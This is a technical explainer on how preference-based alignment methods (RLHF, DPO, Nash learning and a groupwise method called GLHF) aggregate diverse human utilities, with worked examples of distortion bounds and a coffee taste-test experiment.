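Suppose 19.9% of people value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80.1% value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With β = 5, people in the first group choose a over another answer 99.3% of the time, and people in the second group do so 37.8% of the time. Overall, a wins half its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another, so the data give the learner no way to tell any answer from the rest. But the average utility of a is 0.199, while that of every other answer is 0.080. If there are a hundred answers, the learner can only guess which one has the highest average utility.

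This happens because the logistic link is curved. The first group's utility gap is ten times as large as the second group's, but its choice rate is only four times as far from 50%. If the link were linear, with a choice rate of one half plus half the utility gap, the average choice rate would determine the average gap, and people would choose option a 55.9% of the time.

Asking each person for two comparisons can help. If a person's two answers are independent given their utilities, they choose a in both of its comparisons 31% of the time, but choose any other answer over two ordinary rivals only 25% of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions on the structure of utilities, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people of each type there are. They also note that how long people take to choose gives information about how strongly they feel.

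Shirali and colleagues use the link between two labels from the same person to correct DPO approximately. An exact correction needs much more information. If one person of each type labels every pair, the odds of everyone choosing x rather than everyone choosing y are exp(β × the sum of their utility gaps), from which we can calculate the average gap. A training loss based only on the cases where everyone agrees finds the right policy, but it ignores the rest of the data. If ten types each choose x 70% of the time, they all agree in only 2.8% of cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss that trains the policy directly can use the cases where people disagree and still guarantee finding the right policy. Separate reward models for each type can use all the data, but they take more computation to train and more storage.

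### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half the average utility it could have achieved by knowing everyone's utilities. They study one prompt with a finite list of responses and an unlimited number of users, whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 but may otherwise differ in any way. Each user compares one or more pairs of responses and follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same β.

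The example with answer a has a ratio of about 2.48. The ratio grows if the second group's utilities shrink towards zero and the group sizes change to keep every comparison tied. In the limit it reaches

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

When there are many possible responses, no method that uses one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below 1.08 at β = 1 or 2.53 at β = 5. Even if users make several comparisons each, these limits still apply to every method that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others, including RLHF and Nash learning.

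These numbers depend on the 0-to-1 scale. On that scale, β = 1 means people choose the best possible response over the worst possible one 73% of the time, and β = 5 means they do so 99.3% of the time. People who choose more reliably reveal less about how much they care, so the bound rises without limit as β grows. Distortion also depends on where zero lies. If everyone's utilities were between 0.5 and 1, even the worst policy would achieve at least half the best possible average.

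### Why Nash learning reaches the bound

Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no allowed rival beats, has exactly this distortion. The proof by Gölz and colleagues needs only two straight lines. Let p be the probability that one person chooses x over y, and let c = σ(β) − ½. Then

p − ½ ≤ (β/4) · u(x) − c · u(y)

If x is better, the utility gap is positive, and the logistic curve stays below its tangent at a gap of zero because the curve is steepest there, with slope β/4. If x is worse, the curve stays below the line that joins its values at gaps of −1 and 0, which has slope c. Both lines lie below the right-hand side because utilities aren't negative and c is at most β/4. With β = 5, β/4 is 1.25 and c is 0.493.

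Now let x come from the Nash policy π and y from π*, the allowed policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every allowed rival, including π*. If U is a policy's average utility over all users, averaging over people and responses gives

0 ≤ (β/4) · U(π) − c · U(π*)

so U(π*)/U(π) is at most β/(4c), which equals the lower bound above.

The proof holds for any data distribution, any reference policy, and any KL budget, provided both players in the game must stay within the budget. Gölz and colleagues also show that with the usual KL penalty instead of a budget, the resulting policy has the same guarantee against every policy that is no further from the reference than it is.

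This seems to conflict with Whitfill and Slocum's example, in which the model with better style beats the medically safer one. The two results make different assumptions about how reliably people notice small improvements. If the medical correction is worth 1 and each improvement in style is worth 0.002, then with β = 5 people choose the better style only 50.25% of the time. The safer model then wins 66% of comparisons, and Nash learning picks it. The guarantee therefore assumes that people choose almost at random when little is at stake. If they reliably reject spelling mistakes that hardly matter to them, a single β doesn't describe their choices and the guarantee no longer holds.

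### RLHF without a KL constraint

If there is no limit on how far training can move the policy, RLHF always gives the Borda winner. DPO does the same in this setting, where the policy can take any form. Gölz and colleagues show that when β is large, the resulting distortion is at least about β, which is twice that of Nash learning. They also show that it never exceeds the square of Nash learning's distortion.

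In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) study elections in which voters rank all the candidates with Bradley-Terry noise. They prove that the Borda count's distortion is at most twice that of Nash learning, which is a tighter upper limit than the square once β exceeds about 3.8.

| β | Nash learning | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
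| 5 | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 10.0 |

Copeland's rule, which counts the pairwise majority votes that each candidate wins, has the same limit that Alipour and Goyal found for Borda. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers in effect apply this rule when they replace individual labels with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model.

Rules that use only first choices do much worse. With β = 5 and at least 150 candidates, the distortion of plurality voting can reach about 73, because similar candidates split the vote. Voting theorists had found that when voters never make mistakes, plurality has the lowest distortion of any rule that doesn't randomise, while the distortion of Borda and Copeland is unbounded. A small amount of noise in people's choices therefore reverses the ranking, in favour of the rule implicit in RLHF.

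Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices between two models' responses, so similar limits apply to the average utility of its top model. But Gölz and colleagues warn that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often. When the chance of showing one option depends on the other, there may be no limit based on β alone.

### RLHF close to a reference policy

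With a KL constraint, RLHF can do far worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can grow exponentially with β. Here is a version of their example with β = 5:

| Response | Utility to 3% of people | Utility to 97% of people | Average utility | Chosen over c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.970 | |

In a direct comparison, 71% of people choose a over b. But if c appears in the data more than about 110 times as often as a or b, the fitted scores depend mainly on comparisons with c, and b scores higher than a. This matters only if the policy can't give c, which scores highest. For example, if the reference policy gives a and b about equally often and c almost never, RLHF uses its KL budget to give b nearly every time, whereas Nash learning chooses a. The average utility under RLHF is then about 0.03 instead of 0.19.

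With β = 10, a minority of 0.02% is enough to produce the same mistake, and a is then worth 500 times as much as b on average. This only happens if c appears in the data at least 21,000 times as often as the other two.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch between the data and the reference policy, not from RLHF itself. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme fitted scores before policy training. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of a response's frequency in the data to its frequency under the reference policy. For a typical range of KL penalties, the distortion grows in proportion to βB, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the two distributions are the same, it grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning.

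The example above requires a very large mismatch. RLHF scores c far above b, so it will use its KL budget to make c more likely unless the reference policy almost never gives c. For the trained policy to give b 98% of the time and c less than 1%, the reference policy's probability of giving c must be below about 10⁻⁵⁰, which makes B at least 115. A single long text can be that improbable, but it wouldn't make up 99% of the dataset unless the developer had taken the data from somewhere other than the reference policy. This fits the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

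The two papers don't contradict each other, because Gölz and colleagues let the worst case include any combination of dataset and reference policy and left open what happens when the two match. The more favourable result applies to a developer who draws both responses in each comparison independently from the reference policy and clips the rewards. It is less reassuring for someone who trains on a public dataset of other models' responses. It also leaves a constant factor unspecified, so it doesn't show that RLHF achieves 2.53 at β = 5. Both papers assume that every person follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same β.

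### Serving groups differently

A policy that can treat users differently may do better than any fixed policy. If half of users value only x and the other half value only y, knowing which half a user belongs to raises the best average utility from 0.5 to 1. Chatbots with user accounts often have some information about what a user values, such as custom instructions and remembered conversations.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy that depends on the groups a user belongs to. The problem is harder because the groups may overlap. For example, a young parent who works from home belongs to three groups but can get only one answer. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would spread the data too thinly, since 20 groups have about a million possible combinations.

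Their method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), keeps one policy and one weight for each group. For each user in the training data, it goes through these steps:

1. Mix the policies of the user's groups, giving more influence to groups with larger weights.
2. Draw one response from the mixture and another at random from the remaining responses, and ask the user to choose.
3. In the policies of all the user's groups, make the winner more likely and the loser less likely.
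4. Raise the weights of those groups whose own policies seem to do better than the mixture, and lower the others.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all the rounds. No fixed policy in the KL budget can beat it by more than a small margin in any group. The bound on this margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of group members in the data, and grows only slowly with the number of groups. The straight-line argument for Nash learning then applies within each group, so as the data grow, each group's distortion relative to its best fixed policy falls to at most 1.08 at β = 1 or 2.53 at β = 5.

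The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members mostly agree. Suppose a group's members would get an average utility of 0.90 if each received their own favourite response, and 0.85 if they all received the single best response for the group. With β = 5 and plenty of data, GLHF guarantees them an average of at least 0.77, a distortion of at most 1.10. If everyone in the group has the same favourite and the KL budget allows the policy to give it every time, the distortion approaches 1.

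Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees. They used 3,369 people's ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison for each person in the training data. The six groups were the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table shows the distortion for whichever group fared worst, measured on people left out of training. It also includes a study in which a language model played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue.

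| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.08 means that the worst-served group got about 93% of what its own best fixed policy would have given it, compared with 78% under Nash learning. In the coffee study, Nash learning raised the population's average utility but left the worst-served group worse off than a random cup would have. The version of GLHF without groups had almost the same problem, so the improvement comes from the group information, not the training procedure.

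The theory doesn't explain these results. The simulated people made no mistakes except when breaking ties, and the distortion bound is infinite for people who choose this way. The dataset was also too small. With four coffees and six groups, the theorem requires about 190,000 comparisons from a group to guarantee at 95% confidence that no rival beats the policy by more than 55% to 45%. GLHF still kept its lead when Brodkey and colleagues added Bradley-Terry noise. With β = 4, its worst-group distortion for coffee was 1.09, against 1.27 for Nash learning. With very noisy choices (β of 1 or less), a version that compared random pairs did slightly worse than serving every coffee equally often.

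The choice of groups probably helped too. Brodkey and colleagues picked the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a separate sample, and deliberately included some whose tastes differed from the average. A developer will gain little from groups that barely predict people's preferences, and the guarantee doesn't cover groups that nobody named. Shirali and colleagues point out that even when preferences differ, a single policy may be better where truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

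### The average or the worst-off

If the policy can't treat people differently, the developer has to decide how much weight to give each person's utility. Suppose 80% of people value x at 1.0 and y at 0.7, while the other 20% value x at 0 and y at 0.6. Then x has the higher average utility, 0.80 compared with 0.68 for y, but the worst-off group gets 0 from x and 0.6 from y.

MaxMin-RLHF would choose y. It sorts the comparisons into clusters with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each, and trains the policy to give the worst-off cluster as much reward as possible. This applies the maximin rule to groups of real people instead of to one person's possible utilities. The case for the rule is stronger here, because all the groups exist, whereas at most one of a person's candidate utilities is true. But the rule ignores everyone except the worst-off group. If another response were worth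 0.62 to the majority and 0.61 to the minority, the rule would choose it over y, and the majority would lose 0.08 so that the minority could gain 0.01.

Comparisons also don't show who is worst off. Adding a constant to all of one group's utilities leaves its choices unchanged, so these two populations produce the same data:

| | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
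| First population, x | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| First population, y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| Second population, x | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Second population, y | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The average favours x by 0.12 in both cases, but the maximin choice switches from y to x. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, the only aggregates that rank the responses the same way for all utilities consistent with the data are weighted sums, with or without an added constant. This rules out maximin and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities. They recommend equal weights, since any others would need a strong justification.

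The result shows which aggregates the data can support, but it doesn't tell us which one is fair. Even the average depends on assuming that everyone has the same β, which we can't confirm from choices alone.

A developer who wants to protect minorities can avoid the problem with constants by measuring each group's gain over a baseline. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline that chooses between the two options at random, and maximises average utility subject to a limit on how far anyone may fall below it. When utilities are weighted sums of known features, this is a linear problem over a convex set, and maximin protection is a special case.

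In the example, the random baseline gives the majority 0.85 and the minority 0.30. The developer has to choose how much anyone may lose relative to this baseline. If the limit is 0.1, the best policy gives x two thirds of the time, which achieves an average of 0.76 and leaves the minority with 0.20. If the limit is zero, the policy has to stay at the baseline, with an average of 0.74. The second population in the table leads to the same policies because the gains and losses are the same.

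People who know that a developer will average their stated utilities may also exaggerate how much they care, to pull the average towards their own favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody can gain by lying if the developer instead follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person. But in Alipour and Goyal's elections, the distortion of that rule grows in proportion to the number of candidates, because a person's favourite may be worth very little to everyone else.
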